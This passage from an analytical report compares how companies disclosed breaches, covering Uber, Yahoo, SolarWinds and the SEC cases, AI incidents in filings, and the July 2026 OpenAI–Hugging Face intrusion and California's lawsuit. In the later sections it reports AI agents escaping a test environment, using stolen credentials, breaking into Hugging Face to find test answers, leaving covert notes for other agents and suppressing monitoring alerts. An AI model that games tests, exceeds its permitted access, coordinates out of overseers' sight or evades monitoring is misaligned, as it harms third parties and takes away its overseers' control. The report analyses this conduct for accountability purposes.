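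The appeals also raised arguments about the effect on honest researchers. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Ninth Circuit in a filing that Sullivan's reading of the law would let companies excuse a completed crime whenever it suited them (summarised by MLex in *US DOJ opposes appellate rehearing on conviction of former Uber security officer*, 2025). The court left open whether a bug bounty programme can authorise a researcher in advance, which is how ordinary programmes work. The ruling does not make it a crime to pay an honest researcher.

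### How Uber disclosed later breaches

In September 2022, while Sullivan was on trial, an intruder broke into Uber's internal systems. Uber had to take some operations offline, according to Dark Reading's *Uber Breached, Again, After Attackers Compromise Third-Party Cloud*. It confirmed the incident publicly the same day and published a fuller account within four days. Uber disclosed this breach far sooner than the 2016 one, but it could hardly have hidden it, because the intruder had announced himself to employees and talked to reporters.

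Less publicised incidents are a better test of Uber's willingness to disclose. On 23 August 2024, Uber emailed drivers about an incident involving images of their licences. In its *Notice of Security Incident* (2024), Uber said that it knew of no misuse and did not believe the incident put them at risk. A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible might have decided on that basis not to tell drivers, although state law may have required Uber to do so.

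The most recent case resembles the 2016 breach more closely because it also involved drivers' licence numbers. A supplier told Uber on 9 October 2026 that someone had used stolen credentials to enter Uber's account. Uber cut its connections with the supplier and confirmed on 13 October that the intruder had reached personal data. Its notice to the people affected was dated 10 November, 28 days later (Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach*, 2026). *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) put the number of affected drivers at 150,000.

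Uber took four weeks to notify people of this breach, much less than the year it took before. But the notice did not name the supplier or list the kinds of data involved. TechCrunch reported that the supplier was Fireworks AI, an AI company, and that the data included licence information. Drivers who relied on the notice alone would not have learned either fact.

Uber's freight business began investigating an incident in August 2026 after hackers claimed to have leaked a million files, according to The Next Web's *Uber Freight investigates cyber incident after hackers claim million-file leak*. As in September 2022, the intruders had already made the matter public.

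It is hard to say which penalty improved Uber's disclosure. The company replaced its chief executive and disclosed the 2016 breach before it had paid any penalty. The FTC's reporting duty and the states' settlement followed within a year, and Sullivan was convicted four years after that. The FTC order is the most plausible lasting influence, since it runs until 2038 and carries a penalty for each breach Uber fails to report. But it only applies where another law already requires Uber to notify a government body, so it gives the company no new reason to report a near miss.

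### The effect on security officers

The conviction worried people in Sullivan's profession. In a 2024 survey by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds of chief security officers were concerned about personal liability, slightly more than the year before. The SEC had charged SolarWinds' security chief in the meantime, so the rise was not necessarily due to the Uber case. Concern about liability also doesn't show that anyone reported an incident sooner or kept better records.

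The rulings give security officers good reason to escalate incidents. Telling the chief executive did not protect Sullivan, but his position would have been much stronger if he had also told the general counsel and the lawyers dealing with the FTC, and if the agreements had been accurate. An officer in a similar position should therefore want written proof that they informed whoever answers the regulator's questions, and might refuse to sign a statement they know is out of date.

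The prosecution could also discourage companies from keeping written records. Some of the most damaging evidence against Sullivan came from the log where his team recorded its worries during the response to the breach. Investigators learned a great deal from those comments, which would also help engineers trying to prevent another breach. But an officer who mainly fears prosecution may discuss such worries by phone, or ask a lawyer to run the investigation so that its findings stay confidential. Regulators would then have less evidence, even if companies reported more breaches.

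## Yahoo, SolarWinds and disclosure to investors

Uber was privately held in 2016, so it had no public investors to inform about its breach. Yahoo was publicly traded and kept a much larger breach out of its filings for almost two years. The SEC later fined Yahoo and a few other companies for misleading investors about breaches. Its most ambitious such case, against the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, ended without a penalty.

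### What companies must tell investors

A listed US company files an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and, after certain major events, a current report (Form 8-K). It generally has to disclose only what is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. When an event's consequences are uncertain, courts consider both how likely they are and how large they would be. For example, a 10% chance of a $1 billion settlement is an expected cost of $100 million, which would matter to investors in a company earning $200 million a year but hardly to investors in one earning $100 billion. Harm to people other than investors is material only if it could affect the company's value.

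A July 2023 rule gives companies four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident. The disclosure, filed on Form 8-K, must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, and it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". A company that reasonably needs six weeks to assess the damage can therefore still file on time. The US Attorney General can also allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

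Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the four-day requirement, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). They argued that public filings conflict with confidential reporting systems meant to protect critical infrastructure. The rule was still in force in September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described it.

### Yahoo's two years of silence

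Hackers linked to Russia broke into Yahoo's systems in 2014. By December, Yahoo's security team had determined that the hackers had copied the personal data of at least 108 million users, and probably the whole user database. Yahoo's security chief told senior managers and the legal team within days, unlike Uber's, who hid his company's breach from its lawyers. These details come from the SEC's order against Altaba (2018), as Yahoo renamed itself after selling its main business. The managers and lawyers never properly assessed whether Yahoo had to disclose the breach, and they did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers. Yahoo notified only the 26 users whose email accounts the hackers had entered.

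Over the next two years, Yahoo filed two annual and five quarterly reports that warned a breach could lead to lawsuits and lost revenue but did not mention that one had already happened. An investor reading the warning would reasonably have assumed that Yahoo had so far avoided a serious breach, so the filings were more misleading than if Yahoo had left the subject out.

In 2016 Yahoo negotiated the sale of its main business to the telecoms company Verizon. When Verizon asked about past breaches, Yahoo sent a spreadsheet listing four minor ones. By June, Yahoo's new security chief had told at least one senior manager that hackers had probably stolen the entire user database. Verizon agreed on 23 July to pay $4.83 billion, and Yahoo still stated in the contract that it knew of no breach likely to seriously harm the business.

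Yahoo disclosed the breach on 22 September 2016 and said it had affected 500 million accounts. Its shares fell 3% the next day, which cut its market value by nearly $1.3 billion. In February 2017 Verizon obtained a $350 million (7.25%) reduction in the price it would pay for Yahoo's operating business.

That reduction reflected more than a penalty for silence. Verizon would probably have offered less if it had known about the breach from the start, and Yahoo had discovered a second breach by the time the companies agreed on the new price. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, Yahoo learned in late 2016 of a theft from August 2013 and promptly announced that it had affected 1 billion users. Yahoo raised the figure to all 3 billion of its accounts in October 2017.

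The SEC found that Yahoo had been negligent, and in April 2018 the company agreed to pay $35 million without admitting or denying the findings. In the announcement by the SEC (2018), an enforcement director said the agency would not "second-guess" companies that decide in good faith what to disclose about a cyberattack, but he considered Yahoo's response far too poor to qualify.

Private lawsuits cost Yahoo more than the fine. It settled with shareholders for $80 million, and a separate suit against its former directors and officers settled for $29 million. Users received a $117.5 million settlement covering several breaches. Yahoo's general counsel resigned without severance pay, and its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, lost her 2016 bonus.

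The SEC penalty and the $80 million shareholder settlement, which total $115 million, were the payments most clearly tied to misleading investors. If disclosing the breach would have lowered the sale price by the same $350 million, then by the calculation in the first section, hiding it would have been cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 75%. If the SEC penalty had been the only extra payment, that threshold would have been 91%. Yahoo's chance of discovery was probably high, because a buyer was examining the company and Yahoo's security team had received reports that users' passwords might be for sale online.

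Yahoo's filings improved before it paid the fine. In its next quarterly report, it wrote that its security measures "may be breached, as they were in the Security Incident". It later conceded that its disclosure procedures had been ineffective since the end of 2014. The sale, the lawsuits and the SEC's investigation were all under way by then, so the $35 million fine probably changed little at Yahoo.

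### The four companies fined in October 2024

In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The updates gave the hackers a way into the networks of customers who installed them. On 22 October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that had played down how the hack affected them. The settlements doubled the SEC's total of cybersecurity disclosure cases against public companies from four to eight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Files Actions Against 4 Public Companies for Negligent Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024). With so few cases, a company deciding whether to disclose a breach had little reason to expect a penalty from the SEC.

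The blogger Dissent (2024), in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, reproduced the SEC's announcement, which gives the following findings and penalties.

| Company | What it told investors | What it left out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of its emails | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
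| Check Point | A generic description of intrusions and their risks | The Orion intrusion | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Hackers had broken in and taken some source code | What the code did, and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed | $990,000 |

Of the four companies, Unisys paid the most and was the only one the SEC also charged with poor disclosure procedures. It made the same mistake as Yahoo by describing something that had already happened as a possibility. The educational publisher Pearson had settled a similar case in August 2021 (Israel Desks, *December Edition 2025*, 2025).

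Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the settlements. According to McGuireWoods' *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024), they thought the SEC was judging victims of a crime with hindsight and penalising them for omitting details that investors would not have considered important. They also feared that other companies would respond by filling their reports with trivial incidents. The law firm Davis Polk wrote in *SEC charges public companies with inadequate disclosures* that the SEC's rules do not require a company to update risk factors that are still accurate, although the Check Point case implied that some updating was necessary.

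The dissent is persuasive about Mimecast and Avaya, which had told investors about the attack and were penalised over the level of detail. It is much less persuasive about Unisys, because most investors would want to know that a "hypothetical" risk had already occurred twice. Oddly, Avaya and Mimecast paid almost exactly as much for their partial accounts of the attack as Check Point, which had not mentioned it. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, companies that come forward should get a discount, but these two received none for the part they had disclosed.

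### The case against SolarWinds and its security chief

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. According to a July 2024 legal note carried by Publicnow (2024), this was the SEC's first case to allege deliberate or reckless fraud over a company's cybersecurity disclosures, and its first over such disclosures to charge an individual executive. Its earlier cases had alleged negligence.

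Much of the evidence came from Brown's messages. In October 2018 he wrote in an internal presentation that SolarWinds' security "leaves us in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets". That month the company filed a document for investors with only generic warnings about cyberattacks. Jenner & Block's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO With Fraud* also describes the SEC's complaint about the company's first Form 8-K on the hack, filed in December 2020. SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had inserted code into Orion. The SEC alleged that the company left out that the hackers had already used the code against customers several times.

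National Law Review's *SEC Fines Four Companies for SolarWinds-Related Cyber Incident Disclosure Failures* (2024) notes that a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024. He rejected the claims about the December 2020 filing, which he found gave investors a fair picture of how serious the attack was. SolarWinds had made that filing within days of learning about the hack, while its understanding was still changing. He let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over a statement on the company's website that had described strong security practices well before the hack.

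The ruling gives some protection to any company that has to write its first report under a short deadline, if the report is incomplete but conveys the severity of the incident. It does not protect the company from liability for earlier security claims that its staff knew were false.

The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The SEC's leadership had changed since the lawsuit began, and Peirce and Uyeda now belonged to the majority. Neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid the SEC anything, although SolarWinds had settled with its shareholders for $26 million in 2022. The four customers had paid the SEC a total of about $7 million.

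### Whether silence pays

A few enforcement cases cannot show what usually happens to companies that hide a breach. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld attack, compared with about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed one.

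Withheld attacks may have led to larger losses than disclosed ones (3.6% against 0.7%) because they were more severe. Amir, Levi and Livne favour this explanation, and conclude that managers disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones. If a severe attack would have cost a company 3.6% even with prompt disclosure, concealment added nothing to the loss and offered a chance of avoiding it. If the whole difference was instead punishment for concealment, disclosure would cost 0.7% for certain, while concealment would cost 3.6% only if someone discovered the attack. Silence would then have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19%.

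Their data also cannot include attacks that nobody ever discovered, where silence worked best. They estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. On that estimate, outside suspicion is a large part of what prompts disclosure.

Rules can produce more disclosure without making it more informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on the warnings companies give investors about cybersecurity risks. Companies that gave these warnings used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were informative. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include them regardless of their exposure, and the warnings predicted breaches less well. The 2023 rule is meant to avoid this by requiring companies to report specific events, but the company still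 decides whether an event is material.

Disclosure to investors has changed behaviour in at least one dangerous industry, mining. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The requirement applied whether or not a particular accident was material, so operators had less room to decide that investors would not care.

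### AI incidents in companies' filings

AI incidents appear in filings only under the ordinary materiality test or, if they involve a breach, the cybersecurity rule. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often this happens. They took incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. For each incident, they then searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

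| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the kind of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. To check their searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no disclosures they had missed. The three lawsuit cases are less certain, because a second coder disagreed with how each was classified.

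The study did not assess how many of the 307 incidents were material, and the number cannot be worked out from its figures. Two of the four identified incidents were very probably material, given their large reported costs. The property company Zillow took charges of about $304 million to close a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm, and GM reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise.

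Companies were probably legally required to disclose few of these incidents to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla rated the harm as severe in 42 incidents, moderate in 50 and limited in 215. Severity is only a rough guide to financial impact, since Zillow's algorithm lost the company money without injuring anyone, and a death may cost a very large company little. But 238 of the incidents involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft, and few incidents would noticeably affect the value of companies that size. The study therefore doesn't show that companies illegally concealed 98% of their AI incidents. Every incident in the sample had also attracted some publicity before it entered the database, whereas Yahoo's investors could learn about its breach only from Yahoo.

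Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample of 1,901 incidents, of which companies themselves reported 33, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, the company had never warned investors about the type of risk involved. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in 2% of cases involving wider social harms such as disinformation. This difference is consistent with companies reporting what threatens their own finances, since a crash is more likely to lead to lawsuits and recalls than damage to public debate is.

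General warnings are becoming more common. The share of incidents where the company disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Yet companies rarely revised their warnings to reflect what had happened. Meta, for instance, added the risks of AI agents to its filings without acknowledging that one of those risks had already materialised. The SEC penalised Yahoo and Unisys for similar wording, but to penalise Meta it would have to show that the omitted incident mattered to investors, which is harder with such a large company.

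*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the SEC define "material AI incidents", such as systematic model failures and major service outages, on the model of its cybersecurity rule. A definition would leave companies less room to interpret the term narrowly, but it would not apply to a company with no public investors. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, OpenAI, which is private, is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic filed for a US stock market listing in October 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Once listed, it would be subject to the SEC's cybersecurity rule, as Alphabet and Microsoft already are.

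## OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", but the SEC's rules for listed companies did not apply because OpenAI has no public shareholders. OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it, whereas Uber and Yahoo kept quiet about their breaches for a year or more. But the announcement did not mention warning signs that an OpenAI team had seen in May, and California has since sued the company, alleging in part that it misled the public.

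### What OpenAI noticed and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report that the company published on 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what its agents had done, but OpenAI wrote the account itself.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
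| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the same service, against OpenAI's restrictions |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agent messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage of the service, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
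| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds details to the announcement |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

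The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in late May did not get the message to the right people, much as happened at Blackbaud. OpenAI has admitted that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the agents had set up an improvised message board. The leaders fixed the faults they could see, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. OpenAI has also admitted that it handled early warning signs badly and should have responded sooner to some of them.

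Reporting rules rarely cover near misses such as misbehaviour inside a company's own test, so the failure in May looks mainly like a failure to escalate. It may have been more than that, since Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites Reuters reporting that linked OpenAI's agents to a hijacked German website in the same month.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did. By then it had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

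OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing quickly, but by then it had little to gain from staying silent. Hugging Face had already published an account, involved the police and begun reconstructing the attack. If OpenAI expected a 90% chance that someone would trace the intrusion to its agents, then by the calculation in the first section, concealment would have left it better off only if the extra harm from being caught was less than a ninth of the harm from disclosing honestly.

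### How OpenAI found out

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would probably conclude that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later account, the alert concerned activity in OpenAI's systems. It came on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

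Drawing on a video of the Black Hat talk, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. California gives a less favourable account in its lawsuit, which says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

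These accounts are compatible if OpenAI first noticed trouble in its own systems and then learned the rest from its contact with Hugging Face. In that case, California's version understates what OpenAI found itself. But the July announcement made OpenAI's detection sound better than it was, and detection mattered to anyone judging whether the company could control its agents.

### What the July announcement left out

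OpenAI called the July findings preliminary and promised more. It named one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and said the models had used stolen credentials. It did not mention the May observations, the security incident of 5 July or the decision to restart the tests afterwards. It also left out that agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents accessed credentials for several internal systems in that infrastructure.

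The missing facts came out in stages. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the intrusion, and a few more in other tests. It also corrected its first announcement, which had called the second model a "pre-release model" and so suggested a product on its way to customers. OpenAI now said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The public first heard about the agents' message board on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's August account, published five weeks after the first announcement, described what staff had seen in May.

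Some of this delay is normal. OpenAI had connected its agents to the intrusion only the day before, and Hugging Face and other companies needed a quick warning more than a complete history. In the SolarWinds case, Judge Engelmayer accepted an incomplete first filing because it gave investors a fair picture of how serious the attack was. OpenAI's announcement would do reasonably well by that standard, since the company did not play down the intrusion's severity.

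OpenAI's July announcement was weaker on the cause of the intrusion. It said the test ran in "a highly isolated environment", but agents had reached the internet through the same internal service eight weeks earlier, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought that the agents had got out for the first time during this test, by exploiting a flaw nobody knew about. The table of contents of OpenAI's August technical report still lists a section on how the company conducted such tests "in a secure environment".

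No published evidence shows whether the people who wrote the July announcement knew about the May observations. If they did not know, the omission resembles the one by Cruise's paralegal, but if they knew, it is closer to Cruise's decision to let a misleading press statement stand. An outside investigator could have found out by interviewing the May team and reading its messages.

### The scope of the outside investigation

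OpenAI did invite outsiders in, but to study how the agents had behaved. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They published a 91-page report on the same day that OpenAI published its own. METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026).

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, but METR explained that the researchers concentrated mostly on the last seven. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes. Mission Local reported that they had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how far its security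 had failed.

| Question | In scope? |
|---|---|
| How the agents behaved and collaborated during the intrusion | Yes |
| What OpenAI staff saw in late May | No |
| Whether OpenAI responded properly to the warning signs | No |
| How OpenAI investigated after the alert of 19 July | No |

The scope therefore excluded the two periods that matter most for disclosure: late May, when an OpenAI team first saw the problem, and 19 to 21 July, when the company worked out what had happened and decided what to announce. The 18 days included the security incident of 5 July, but the researchers had agreed not to judge OpenAI's response.

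A narrow scope is not evidence of concealment. The researchers stated the limits of their work, and Redwood wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. The researchers specialise in the behaviour of AI models, and three people could not have examined a large company's decisions in six days. Even Quinn Emanuel's much larger inquiry could not establish everything that Cruise's staff knew.

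But Cruise and GM did commission that inquiry, and it produced evidence that damaged Cruise and some of its managers. OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". He added that OpenAI seemed to have carried on as usual despite the warning signs. OpenAI has since cited the independent report as evidence of its transparency. That is fair with regard to the agents' behaviour, but the report cannot show what the company knew or when.

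### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The most specific charge of incomplete disclosure comes from California's complaint against OpenAI. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that its agents had got out of control more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, about two-thirds were missing from the public account.

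It is unclear how much this omission matters. The 80 incidents could include many brief lapses that harmed nobody, and publishing every one might make the serious ones harder to notice, as the SEC's dissenting commissioners feared would happen with breaches. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found a "small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. That statement could be accurate even if there were 80 incidents in total, because most might not have involved credentials.

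California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave a more serious description of the 80 incidents, saying they involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites" (quoted from CNBC in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had not supplied the details his office needed to evaluate them. A regulator cannot tell from a count alone which incidents were trivial and which were as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, so even an accurate total would be an incomplete disclosure in the sense used here. Without those details, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI chose its 27 incidents because they were the most serious or because outsiders already knew about them.

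### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. He served a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

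The suit mainly alleges poor safeguards and misleading statements. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office invokes the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is an incident reporting law. California's SB 53 does require frontier labs to report some incidents, but an official from the governor's emergency services office had told legislators on 10 August that the hack did not meet its reporting threshold.

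OpenAI has already conceded many of the facts behind the claim about safeguards. It did not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment anyway, and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's admission that one team saw the warning signs partly supports this allegation, but it does not show what senior managers knew.

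The state's claim about misleading statements concerns OpenAI's general safety practices. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The claim against SolarWinds that survived longest also concerned older statements about security, not the first account of the attack. That case involved securities law, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that OpenAI's older assurances could cause it more legal trouble than the gaps in its July announcement.

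California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), says the company supplied a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. If this account is accurate, OpenAI gave investigators little information about its internal decisions, which they would need to establish who knew what in May.

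OpenAI has not had long to comply, though. The state sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often negotiate which documents they must produce and deliver them in batches. A court could compare the subpoena with the documents supplied and decide whether OpenAI was stonewalling or just slow, but for now the state's account is one side of a dispute.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described the company's response since July as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical report, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's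 office and would continue to. His point about other labs may be true, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI withheld details about its own incidents.

### What California is asking for

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

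The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than Cruise paid in its criminal case. If it counted each person OpenAI misled, and there were one million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The claim for profits is similarly uncertain because OpenAI never sold the research model that drove the intrusion. The state would probably need to link the profits to customers who relied on the company's safety assurances.

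A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could hurt the company more than a penalty near the lower figure, because it might force OpenAI to delay new models, much as the suspension of Cruise's permits halted its driverless service. But Bonta, unlike the California DMV, has to persuade a judge first, and OpenAI can contest both the facts and the remedy.

### Other official inquiries

| Authority | Step taken | What has come of it |
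|---|---|---|
| California emergency services office | Told legislators the hack fell below SB 53's threshold | An official's view, not a court ruling |
| 15 state attorneys general | Demanded that OpenAI preserve its records | No finding |
| California attorney general | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit | Allegations for a court to decide |
| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry | No finding |
| EU AI Office | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | No finding |
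| Members of Congress | Demands for key records | Little disclosure, according to Mission Local |

The 15 attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, acted first, writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early August. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their demand that the company keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, including its agents' use of other accounts and services. Such a letter does not by itself bring out new information, but it makes any later deletion of records much harder to excuse.

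Some officials still had inaccurate information about the model. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" the model in July, but OpenAI says it used the model only internally. Companies usually tell the public much less about models they keep for research than about models they release, so outsiders had little chance of noticing this one before it caused harm.

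The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could become more serious for individuals than the California suit, which is a civil case. Prosecutors were able to charge Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, with obstruction only because the FTC was investigating Uber. OpenAI's staff therefore have good reason to make sure that what the company tells the FTC is accurate and up to date, including its account of what the May team saw.

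The EU AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models under the EU AI Act, sent its information requests after reportedly finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily were insufficient. California similarly complains that it received blog posts in answer to its subpoena. Anthropic's agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so its inclusion in the EU requests gives some support to OpenAI's argument that the problem is not confined to one lab.

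Congress has obtained less. Before California sued, Mission Local reported that members had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Unlike a subpoena, a letter from a member of Congress is not legally binding, and a company can answer it with material it has already published.

### Private suits and customers

Days before California sued, four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face intrusion and stresses that OpenAI did not discover it until days later. But the groups mainly allege that none of the five companies can reliably control its models, whatever it discloses. They seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, which California also uses, and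 the case is pending.

The groups draw much of their evidence from the companies' own warnings. They quote Altman on the danger of superhuman AI and cite a passage in Anthropic's stock market filing about the scale of a possible catastrophe. California uses OpenAI's research in a similar way. Boone notes that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later OpenAI report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. This could make a cautious company less willing to publish such findings. But Bonta uses them partly to argue that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false, and that argument would have been weaker if the company had described its safeguards accurately from the start.

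At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when California filed, but their suits concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and vulnerable adults. Those cases would exist without the Hugging Face intrusion, so they did not result from how OpenAI disclosed it.

Customers had little direct reason to leave, since OpenAI said the incident did not affect their data or the functioning and availability of its products. OpenAI's relationship with Hugging Face also survived. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI gave his company access to its cybersecurity models to help improve Hugging Face's defences. The breach did not stop the chipmaker Nvidia from buying Hugging Face in September for roughly $13 billion.

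OpenAI's clearest reported loss by late August was time. It had paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and moved staff to security and safety work. It reported "significant cost and delays" but gave no figure. OpenAI would have needed to take most of these steps to secure its systems even if it had disclosed everything on 21 July, so little of the cost or delays can be attributed to what its announcement left out.

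## Who was told late about other AI agent intrusions in 2026

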